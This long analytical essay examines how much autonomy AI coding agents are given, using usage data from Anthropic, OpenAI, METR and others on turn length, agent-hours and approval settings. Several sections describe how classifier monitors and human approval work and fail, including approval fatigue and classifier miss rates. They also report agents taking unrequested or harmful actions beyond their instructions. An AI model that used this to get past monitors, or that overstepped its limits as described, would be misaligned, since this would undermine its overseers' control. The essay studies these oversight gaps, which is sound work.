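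Jellyfish Research misreads METR's time-horizon trend to mean that agents will be able to run for four hours on a single task by the end of 2026. METR says explicitly that the time horizon isn't how long an agent can act on its own. To connect the horizon to everyday work, METR (2026) suggests using tool logs or screen recordings to measure how long people spend prompting, waiting for and checking an agent.

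### The case for a deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes from its data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose smoothly, and Anthropic argues that it should have jumped with each new model if turns got longer purely because models improved. It infers that other factors contributed, such as experienced users' growing trust, more ambitious projects and improvements to Claude Code, and that existing models could already do more than people asked of them.

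The smooth rise in turn length is decent evidence that model capability wasn't the only cause, but much weaker evidence that the models had unused ability. Improvements to Claude Code, for instance, let the same model do more than before. If those improvements caused the longer turns, the extra autonomy wasn't available in October.

Better models could also produce a smooth curve. Users don't all switch on release day, and those who do may need weeks to find out which larger jobs the new model can handle. A faster model also shortens turns on familiar tasks, which could partly offset the longer turns on the harder tasks users begin to try. Anthropic's chart pools all models, and few major releases fell between late September and early January, so there were few chances to see a jump.

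Growth looks less smooth in the later data. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reads Anthropic's chart as showing a dip in January and February, then a rebound when Opus 4.6 came out. Jellyfish's data, which separate the models, also show a sharp change around a release, with the 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.7 exceeding 150 minutes during early adoption and settling near 90 by late April.

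Among Jellyfish's customers, the longest Opus 4.6 turns had held at roughly 70 to 100 minutes for two months. This counts against the idea that the model could do much more on its own than users allowed, because turns should then have kept lengthening as trust grew. Turns jumped in length with Opus 4.7, but the jump didn't last, so it may owe more to keen early adopters than to better capabilities.

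Anthropic also contrasts the 42-minute turns with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. It warns that the figures aren't directly comparable, but says they suggest people give models less autonomy than the models can handle. The gap may be mostly because METR measures tasks by how long they take a person, while the turns are measured by how long the agent works. An agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes.

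The median turn is a better candidate for an overhang, since it lasts 45 seconds, which at the same speed equals only about five minutes of human work. But many requests are short because the person needs only a small change, such as renaming a button, and not because they are limiting the agent.

Some of Anthropic's better evidence comes from its own staff's use of Claude Code. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. By May 2026, the success rate on the most open-ended tasks had reached 76%, up 50 percentage points in six months. At least some of the earlier interventions may therefore have been unnecessary. However, the models were improving throughout, so staff may have been giving them more freedom as they became more capable. In that case, staff were already giving the models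 about as much autonomy as they could handle, and there was little overhang. The success rates are also based on Claude's own judgement of the sessions.

A 50% success rate is also too low for most people to leave a task unattended. If the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human-equivalent work, a model with a five-hour horizon has a 95% chance of success only on tasks of about 22 minutes or less. At a 40-hour horizon, the limit rises to about three hours. Real failures aren't this regular, as the GPT-5 results illustrate, but someone who needs reliable work has good reason to delegate only tasks much shorter than the model's horizon.

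The size of the gap depends on the kind of work. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and software can score the answers. The November update added tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. In one, the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

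Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about two-thirds of the grading criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a later round with six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, in which none reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee. For work like this, frequent human input looks more like a sensible response to the models' limits than excessive caution.

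An overhang is most plausible in software, where tests catch many mistakes and a failed attempt is often easy to undo. Even there, the turn-length data aren't enough to measure its size. Measuring it properly would require assigning people with the same model and tasks to step in either often or rarely, then comparing the quality of the finished work and the time they spent checking it.

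## Parallel agents and total agent-hours

One person can delegate more work than the length of a single turn would indicate, because they can start a second agent while the first is still running. OpenAI staff now do this routinely, and at Anthropic agents run for several times as many hours as employees work. Most people outside AI companies still run one agent at a time.

### How one person exceeds 24 agent-hours in a day

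Suppose a programmer starts four agents on a Tuesday:

| Job | Starts | Stops | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite an old module | 9:00 | 17:00 | 8 |
| Write tests | 10:00 | 16:00 | 6 |
| Analyse error logs | 12:00 | 17:00 | 5 |
| Convert a database | 18:00 | 2:00 on Wednesday | 8 |

The total is 27 agent-hours, although the clock time with at least one agent running is only 16 hours, and the programmer may have left at 18:00. The number of agents running at once peaks at three, between 12:00 and 16:00.

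Johnston and colleagues' counting rules for Codex would give the same total, because they assign each turn to the day it starts and so count the whole overnight job towards Tuesday. A 40-minute pause during the log analysis would exceed their 30-minute limit and cut the total to 26 hours and 20 minutes, but a 25-minute pause would not change it. If the programmer had launched the database job from a batch script, the rules would exclude it as non-interactive, and Tuesday's total would be 19 agent-hours.

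### Agent-hours inside and outside OpenAI

On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee ran Codex for 2.5 agent-hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 agent-hours on an average day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock or nine working for eight hours.

The 99th percentile had risen by nearly 88% in the two months since April 7, so it must have been around 38 hours then. Lighter users added fewer hours, but their hours grew by a larger percentage. Growth at OpenAI was therefore broad, whereas in Claude Code only the longest turns got much longer.

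Outside OpenAI, the 99th percentile rose by about 25% among organisational users and about 50% among individuals. Their daily hours remain far below those of OpenAI's staff, and the median outside user runs Codex only occasionally during the day. The median excludes accounts that were inactive that day, so even this user is fairly committed.

A change in the mix of users may be hiding some of the growth outside OpenAI. Codex gained users very quickly in the first half of 2026, and if most of them were light users, they would have pulled the 99th percentile down. Still, in the published figures, the gap between the heaviest users at OpenAI and those elsewhere widened that spring.

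### How many agents people run at once

Johnston and colleagues recorded each user's peak number of simultaneous agents in the week before June 11, counting agents as simultaneous if their turns in different threads overlapped by at least 30 seconds. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran agents in parallel that week (67.4% of organisational users and 63.9% of individuals), and most of the rest peaked at two. At OpenAI, 10.7% of users never ran agents in parallel, and about 28.6% reached five or more.

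A weekly peak can overstate how much people use agents in parallel, because someone whose two agents overlap for 31 seconds once in a week counts as a parallel user for that week. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* also measures how much time people spend with several agents running. In 30 days of Claude Code records from Jellyfish's customers, covering more than 7 million minutes of activity, only 6.1% of the time involved more than one agent.

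The peaks in the two studies are roughly consistent. Among Jellyfish's users, 84% peaked at one or two agents, 11.4% at three and 4.7% at four or more. About 16% therefore reached three or more over a month, compared with just over 10% of Codex users in a week. A longer period gives people more chances to reach a high peak. Even those who reached four or more spent over 80% of their active time with a single agent.

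However, Jellyfish counts sessions and has no data on the subagents a session may start. An agent that splits a job among ten subagents counts as one. The figures therefore measure how many agents a person manages at once, which could stay at one or two while the total number running rises.

Jellyfish also found that people who ran four or more agents were more productive, with a median of 2.3 commits per hour, compared with zero for people who only ever ran one. This is almost no evidence that parallel work helps, because the comparison is mostly between regular users and people who barely tried the tool. The median single-agent user was active for 0.7 hours in the whole month, compared with 32.5 hours for the other group, and so had little chance to overlap two agents or commit anything.

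Even regular users spend little time with several agents running. Jellyfish's main hypothesis is that attention is the limit, because a person can instruct only one agent at a time while the others wait. Jellyfish can't test this with its data, and it may instead be that most people don't have four separate jobs worth delegating in a day. Evidence from Anthropic gives the attention hypothesis some support, at least for people with plenty to delegate.

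### Agent-hours and employee-hours at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., October 2026) compares the hours worked by agents with those worked by the company's staff, using employment and usage records, surveys, calendars and 17 interviews. Agents' hours first exceeded employees' hours in March 2026. By August the ratio was 6 to 1 across the company and 19 to 1 in the research organisation.

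According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, Tencent Technology's (腾讯科技) Chinese account of the study, the March total included both agents that employees directed and agents that ran autonomously. The August ratio covers only agents that employees directed, so the ratio for all agents must have grown at least sixfold in five months, and probably by more.

*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains how the researchers counted hours. They counted agent time in interactive sessions that employees had started, including the time of any subagents but excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. They estimated human time by multiplying the number of employees by 40 hours a week. This assumption is convenient but quite possibly low, since one employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible. If staff averaged 60 hours, the ratio of agent hours to human hours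 would be 4 to 1.

How waits are counted could matter more. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents in interactive sessions spent 80% of elapsed time waiting for a person. Park describes agent-hours as time spent generating output and using tools, which would exclude this waiting. But if waits shorter than 30 minutes did count, some of the six hours would be idle time. At the extreme, if every wait were that short, only a fifth of the total would be work and the ratio would fall to 1.2 to 1.

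Taken at face value, 6 to 1 means 240 agent-hours per employee per week, or about 34 per calendar day. The median at OpenAI was 2.5. The two figures are less contradictory than they look:

- Anthropic's figure is a mean, which a few very heavy users can pull far above the typical employee.
- It includes the hours of subagents, so one request can generate many agent-hours at once.
- It describes August, two months after the Codex figures, at a time when use was growing fast.

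So the typical Anthropic employee probably generates far fewer than 34 agent-hours a day.

### Human attention as the bottleneck

Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. To illustrate this, they estimated how long it would take an employee to read a week of their own agents' output, assuming 0.75 words per token and 250 words per minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by department:

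| Department | Hours to read one week of output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

Given these figures, people can't be looking over most of what these agents write. Engineers and researchers couldn't read a week's output even if they read for all 168 hours of the week. They don't need to read everything, because much of the output is commands, drafts and intermediate notes, and running the tests can be a better check on code than reading it.

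The 80% waiting time is weaker evidence of a bottleneck than it seems. Hochstein, who writes about software and safety, points out that the study does not cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent generates no tokens, so it costs next to nothing, unlike an idle employee who still draws a salary. Some of the waiting agents may have been forgotten by the people who started them.

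Employees' accounts to the researchers are more persuasive. One engineer compared the agents to children who demand help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. The agents have no information about what else the engineer is dealing with, so the engineer has to sort out which requests are worth an interruption.

Employees also devote a growing share of their interactive Claude sessions to managing agents, which the researchers call meta-work. This includes planning for other agents, writing reusable instructions and building dashboards to monitor them. The share rose from 10% to 22%, and it was highest in infrastructure, at 29%. An automated classifier produced these figures from 2,000 one-line chat summaries, a small sample for estimating a single department's share.

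Some of this work is setting up agents to supervise other agents. Staff have had one agent triage requests from the others, or review another's output in a loop. If this works well, human attention will limit agent-hours less than it does now, and people will follow a smaller share of those hours.

Output has risen along with agent activity. Park reports that commits per engineer reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. To separate the effect of agents from other changes, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who didn't, tracking each person monthly. They dated adoption from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The amount of code engineers added rose sharply after adoption.

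The researchers also checked whether the extra code was worse. Comparing code committed by the same person in the same month and directory, they found no difference in how often engineers later deleted or reverted agent-written and human-written code. The comparison is careful, but engineers may give agents the easier changes. The adoption result has a similar weakness, because people choose when to start using agents, and the start of a large coding project is a likely time. As Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) notes, the researchers themselves caution that adoption isn't random and that more code doesn't necessarily mean better code or more benefit to the business.

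### Thirty thousand agents and the research automation index

A month earlier, Anthropic had published different figures about its own agents in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that AI companies track how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee agents and how the companies divide their computing power. In this September 2026 snapshot, about 30,000 agents were running at once inside Anthropic.

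Anthropic has a little over 3,500 employees, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. At 240 agent-hours each a week, they would generate about 840,000 agent-hours, enough to keep 5,000 agents running around the clock. If all those hours fell within a 40-hour working week, 21,000 agents would be running at once. Both numbers are well below 30,000. The most likely reason is that the 30,000 figure includes agents that no employee is directing, which the 6 to 1 ratio from August leaves out. If so, the ratio substantially understates the total agent work at Anthropic.

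The September figures also include an index of how far Claude has taken over AI research and development. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work. The share was under 1% in February. Anthropic intends to publish the measures regularly.

The index uses Epoch AI's automation scale, as described by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. At AL0, AI has no part in the work, and at the levels above that it assists and then collaborates. AI "leads" at AL4, meaning that it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. At AL5, AI works with no human involvement. None of the work that Anthropic measured had reached AL5 by August, but more than 90% was at the level of collaboration or higher.

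To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories within a larger hierarchy. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much of it AI did, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

So Claude both gathered the evidence on its own contribution and graded it. Using a separate grader helps against some errors, but two versions of Claude are likely to share others, such as giving too little weight to a decision that someone made informally and never wrote down. The records may also underrepresent people's work, because agents log everything they do and people don't.

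The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may overstate how much work changed, because the index counts work as led by Claude only once it crosses a threshold. If people did slightly more than half of many tasks in February and slightly less than half in August, the share could jump even though the working day changed only moderately. An increase is still consistent with the growth in agent-hours, which was measured from entirely different records. I would be surprised if the true figure were near zero, but not at all surprised if it were 15% or 35%.

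### What METR could and could not check

These figures come from Anthropic's own data, and outsiders can't reproduce them. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators embedded in the company verify such measures. The closest thing to that verification so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which addresses the related question of how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

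METR had a high level of access to internal evidence. Its main finding, according to AP (2026), is that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid giving away information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

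Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are but can't judge whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion. Full publication might not have settled this. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

A doubling is large, but much smaller than the growth in agent-hours or commits. This gap would be expected if much of the agents' work doesn't relieve the bottlenecks in research. Hiring may also explain some of the doubling. According to Token Runner, Anthropic's total staff tripled in a year while the technical share fell only from 61% to 56%, so the company also had far more researchers and engineers.

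### Whether AI companies foreshadow other workplaces

Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a "leading indicator" for the wider economy. Anthropic was more guarded in an earlier study of its engineers, from December 2025. It acknowledged that its staff were in a privileged position, with early access to new tools and relatively stable careers, but thought their experience might still be an early sign of broader changes.

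OpenAI's history offers some support for this. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex use inside OpenAI in the second half of 2025 looked much like use in outside organisations in June 2026, with engineers well ahead of other departments. If outside firms follow the same path, they are about six months to a year behind OpenAI.

Outside users have also begun to adopt some of these habits. Codex users can save instructions for a recurring job as a reusable "skill". The share of all active users who used at least one skill in a week rose from 5.4% on March 1 to 26.6% on June 11. The figure at OpenAI was 96.2%. Some skills come preinstalled, so using one doesn't always mean someone has reorganised their work, but custom skills were among the main sources of growth.

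Johnston and colleagues compare this with the electrification of factories. At first, owners replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged the factory floor around many small motors, which took decades because it meant rebuilding plants. Companies can rearrange digital work much more cheaply, so the change could come sooner. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, similarly found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI.

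Even when experiments are cheap, OpenAI differs from ordinary firms in other ways. Its staff pay nothing for extra use, whereas an ordinary firm would have to pay for 71 agent-hours a day. Staff at AI companies also know the models unusually well. A hospital or law firm has to work out who is responsible for the result before it gives five agents access to its files.

Johnston and colleagues point out that people use agents differently from place to place, even where the same model is available. This suggests that model quality isn't all that matters, and that access to the right files, managers' expectations and procedures for checking work, which a software update doesn't provide, also count for a lot.

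Outside organisations were already behind OpenAI, and the gap widened between April and June. Agent-hours at the 99th percentile grew by 88% inside OpenAI over that period, but by only 25% in outside organisations.

When a software team has capable agents, no usage limits and managers who want it to delegate, people will probably run several agents at once and then struggle to keep up with them, as they do at AI companies. The experience of AI companies is weak evidence about when other workplaces will reach that point, or whether most will. Anthropic's ratio of 6 to 1 depends on a workforce that few employers resemble, and the outside data doesn't yet suggest that a typical office is approaching it.

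## How often people let agents act without approval

A person running several agents can't check every command before it runs, and since August 2026 Claude Code hasn't required this by default. New sessions start in a mode where a second AI model checks the riskier actions instead of the user. Many people already turned approval requests off under the old default. In early 2026, newer users did so in about 20% of sessions and very experienced users in over 40%.

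### Approval settings in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes six settings:

| Mode | What Claude can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read project files and run commands that change nothing |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files in the project folder |
| Plan | Research and propose changes, but not edit until the user approves the plan |
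| Auto | Most actions, after a second model has checked the riskier ones |
| Don't ask | Only what needs no approval or what the user has permitted in advance; the rest fails without a prompt |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no checks |

Users can add their own rules on top of a mode. For example, they can let Claude run the project's tests without asking, or forbid it from pushing code. A rule that forbids an action applies in every mode, including bypass.

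In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then lets Claude read files and edit the project without further checks. Most other actions, such as running commands and contacting websites, go to a second model, called the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this stops the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and keeps hostile text on web pages from reaching it. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

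Manual mode was the default when Anthropic collected its main data on approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a preview on March 24, and all users could choose it by July 10. It became the default for individual and team plans on August 14, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In current versions, interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code start in auto mode on every plan. People who had chosen another default keep it, and organisations with a special configuration for US health-privacy law start in Manual. Non-interactive runs also start in Manual, and because nobody is there to approve actions, Claude Code blocks any that need approval unless the user has arranged it in advance.

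OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls in Codex. A sandbox limits what the agent can technically reach, and an approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. By default, Codex can read files, edit them and run commands in the project folder, but it must ask before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* notes that users can approve an action once or for the rest of the session. A stricter policy requires approval for any command outside a trusted set. Full access removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts, and OpenAI recommends against it.

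Since April 2026, Codex users have also been able to hand approval requests to a second agent, called Auto-review. Requests go to the user by default, and as of August users still had to switch Auto-review on, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI v0.147.0*. Even when it is on, only the user can permit Codex to operate desktop apps, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar reviewer that is more lenient when less is at stake, according to its *Auto review*.

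*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user in the default mode. Auto-review approved 713 of them and rejected seven, and Codex stopped to ask a person in three cases. On these numbers, a user on the default settings would be asked to approve about 7% of Codex's actions. Approval figures for Claude Code aren't comparable, because its Manual mode also asks about ordinary file edits and so would produce more requests for the same job.

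### Auto-approval and experience in Claude Code

More experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without approval more often, according to Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which has the best data on how approval varies with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, meaning they approved no actions manually, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

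This curve compares users by how many sessions they have completed, so it can't show whether the overall share rose or fell between autumn and February. The growing user base could even have lowered that share, since newcomers auto-approve the least.

The curve also doesn't show that individuals change their habits, because people who use an agent heavily enough to reach 750 sessions may have wanted fewer approval prompts from the start. Anthropic included only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and published the results on February 18, 2026, so even the earliest of them would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750.

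Suppose that among 1,000 new users, 200 always auto-approve and 800 never do. If 80 of the 200 and 120 of the 800 reach 750 sessions, the auto-approve share doubles from 20% to 40% without anyone changing a setting. Auto-approvers would have to be nearly three times as likely as the others to get that far. That difference is large but not absurd, since the tool interrupted people constantly by default at the time.

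Anthropic takes the gradual rise as a sign that trust builds steadily. But the average across thousands of people can rise gradually even if each person changes the setting only once, and Anthropic also smoothed the curve. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the rise may come from people adjusting a cautious default to suit their preferences.

Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. Growing trust and better models may have contributed, but so may the company's rapid hiring, which changed who was in the average. Shorter sessions would also reduce the count, even if people stepped in just as often per hour.

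### Newer figures on auto-approval

Anthropic hasn't published an updated version of the February curve. The closest figures are in its August announcement, where it reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode and that 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. The 25% combines users of all experience levels and reflects only the mode a session started in, so comparing it with February's 20% and 40% can't show whether auto-approval became more common.

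Many users who kept the prompts had turned them off for some commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let Claude run certain commands without asking, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case about 48% of users had given Claude almost unlimited permissions, or only of those who had written a rule, in which case about 24% had.

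OpenAI found that its own staff also let agents act without approval. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority let Codex run any command that begins with "python". They also found a settings file that permanently allowed Codex to launch another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approval prompts.

Neither company has published the share of outside users' sessions that now run under automatic review. Inside OpenAI, Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens used in the Codex desktop app by April 2026. Counting tokens gives extra weight to long jobs, which people most want to run without interruption.

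The share of Claude Code hours without step-by-step approval has probably risen sharply since August because many people keep the default settings. Part of the increase would not reflect less checking, though, because auto mode suspends rules as broad as "allow any Python program", and a user who had written such a rule now gets more checking than before.

### Whether monitoring replaces approval

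Experienced users in the February study also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic infers that as people gain experience, they stop approving each step and instead watch the work, ready to step in when something goes wrong. The increase is evidence against the idea that experienced users simply stop paying attention, since they would then be expected to interrupt less.

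On a rough calculation, the extra interruptions could plausibly make up for the lost approval checks. Around the time of the study, users rejected 7% of approval requests. If a turn involves three requests, the user would reject at least one in about 20% of manually approved turns. Moving 20 turns in every 100 to auto-approve would then remove a rejection from about four of them, and experienced users interrupt about four more turns in every 100. With ten requests per turn, about ten turns would lose a rejection, and the extra interruptions would make up for less than half of them. Claude Code takes around ten actions per turn on average, but many are probably file reads that need no approval.

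It is hard to establish that the same people auto-approve actions and interrupt the agent more often in the same sessions. The interruption and auto-approval rates come from separate curves, and most experienced users' sessions weren't reported as fully auto-approved, so the additional interruptions could have happened in sessions with manual approval. Testing this properly would require comparing auto-approved and manual sessions by the same people on similar tasks.

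There are several other possible explanations:

- **Harder tasks.** People interrupt Claude more on complex work, and experienced users probably assign more of it. Anthropic acknowledges that this could account for some of the rise.
- **Product defaults.** New users started with approval requests, so they could stop a mistake by refusing it and had less need to interrupt.
- **More selective users.** Someone who corrects Claude early may get better results and keep using it, whereas someone who waits for a poor result may give up.

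Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was providing missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had received enough help, and in another 7%, they wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they do so to correct or inform Claude in about 3% of turns.

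The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase as experienced users not intervening "much more often". That is fair in absolute terms, because at a 9% interruption rate per turn, about two-thirds of four-turn sessions would finish without an interruption. Some of those users may have watched throughout and found nothing to correct, but the logs can't distinguish them from users who weren't watching.

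Jellyfish Research classed supervision as low if a person was actively involved for no more than 30% of a turn. Supervision was low in 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length and 83% of those above the 99.9th. Turn length itself explains some of this difference, because two minutes of typing takes up half of a four-minute turn but about 2% of a 94-minute one. Jellyfish also can't tell whether a person was interrupting the agent or giving it more context. Still, the result suggests that people rarely stay busy with an agent during its longest runs, when a mistake has the most time to spread.

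Some experienced users surely monitor their agents closely. The February data are consistent with that, but they would look much the same if heavy users had harder tasks and less patience with approval prompts from the start.

### When Claude stops to ask

In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Both became more common as tasks got more complex, but Claude's requests for clarification increased faster.

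Claude made most of these stops to ask for information or a decision. Anthropic reports that it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to seek diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13% and to ask for passwords or access in 12%. It asked for approval or confirmation before an action in only 11%. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as plan mode may affect how often it stops.

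Claude may ask clarifying questions less often now. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for them, although it still asks when the user's instructions call for it. The February results predate auto mode, and Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures since. If this works as intended, sessions that moved from Manual to auto mode had fewer questions from Claude as well as fewer approval requests.

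### Human involvement in API tool calls

To look beyond Claude Code, Anthropic had Claude analyse 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Of these calls, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

Human involvement was less common on more complex work. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic says this is probably because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

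These percentages are upper bounds because Claude sometimes applied the "human" label when no person was directing the agent, as Anthropic's manual checks showed. For instance, software that moderates online comments sends Claude text that a person wrote, but that person isn't directing the agent. If 10% of the "human" labels were wrong, the true share would be about 66% instead of 73%. Anthropic doesn't give the actual error rate.

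The category is also much broader than approval. A person who gave an instruction and then left could count as involved, even if they never saw the action in question. Human review that happens later, outside the data Anthropic can analyse, would raise total human involvement above the measured 73%. But that review would come after the action, so 73% is best read as an upper limit on supervision at the time the agent acts.

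The real drop may be smaller than the measured one, from 87% to 67%, if Claude wrongly detected human involvement more often in simple tasks, or larger if it did so more often in complex ones. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic has released no newer figures.

### What an approval click catches

Requiring approval protects people only if they sometimes refuse. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests according to Anthropic's first account of auto mode, and 97% according to the August announcement. Anthropic argues that a rate this high suggests many people approve requests by reflex. It notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but 3% of individual permission requests.

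The comparison is suggestive, but plans are open to debate while most individual commands are routine, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all the commands. OpenAI's Auto-review approves around 99% of the requests it receives, and that rate alone doesn't show that it fails to check them. Distinguishing careful from careless approval requires a test that includes actions known to be dangerous.

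Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers rejected six that auto mode allowed.

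The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though people who got through 50 requests may also have approved requests faster from the start. The testers had less reason to be careful than developers at work, because the code wasn't theirs and nothing real was at stake. Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product, but even if real developers were three times as vigilant, they would still have missed more than half of the dangerous commands.

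People did much better in an August 2026 experiment on everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and payments. The assistant attempted 18 actions, and seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Each participant used one of three systems:

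| System | Approval requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model handles routine actions and refers the rest to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the person, and the ones that went ahead did so with someone's approval. Cutting the number of requests from 18 to 10 didn't make people stricter. They approved slightly more, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

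The rules blocked the least because people set most of them (114 of 140) to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan added extra participants to this group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how much they blocked.

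Users don't always object to actions they didn't request. When people had to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which sounds more like good service than overreach. Excluding that call raises the share of actions they blocked from about 60% to 68%. The day was also simulated, so nobody lost any money.

Blocking rates of 60% and 13.6% can both be accurate because the tasks differed. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of familiar actions, spending only about eight seconds on each, and more than a third of the requests deserved suspicion. Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous technical command in a long series of harmless ones. Working with a coding agent is much more like the Anthropic test, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how often users catch dangerous commands when asked to approve them.

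Anthropic re-examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so the auto-mode percentage would look lower if the systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode.

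Automatic checks miss things too. In an earlier test, Anthropic's classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In these misses, it usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. OpenAI's Auto-review caught about 90% of artificial cases of this kind. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

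In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of people who use coding agents, 64% of respondents often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Reading the code afterwards can catch a bug before release, but it can't undo a command that has already deleted data or sent it somewhere else.

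## Delegation and collaboration in the Anthropic Economic Index

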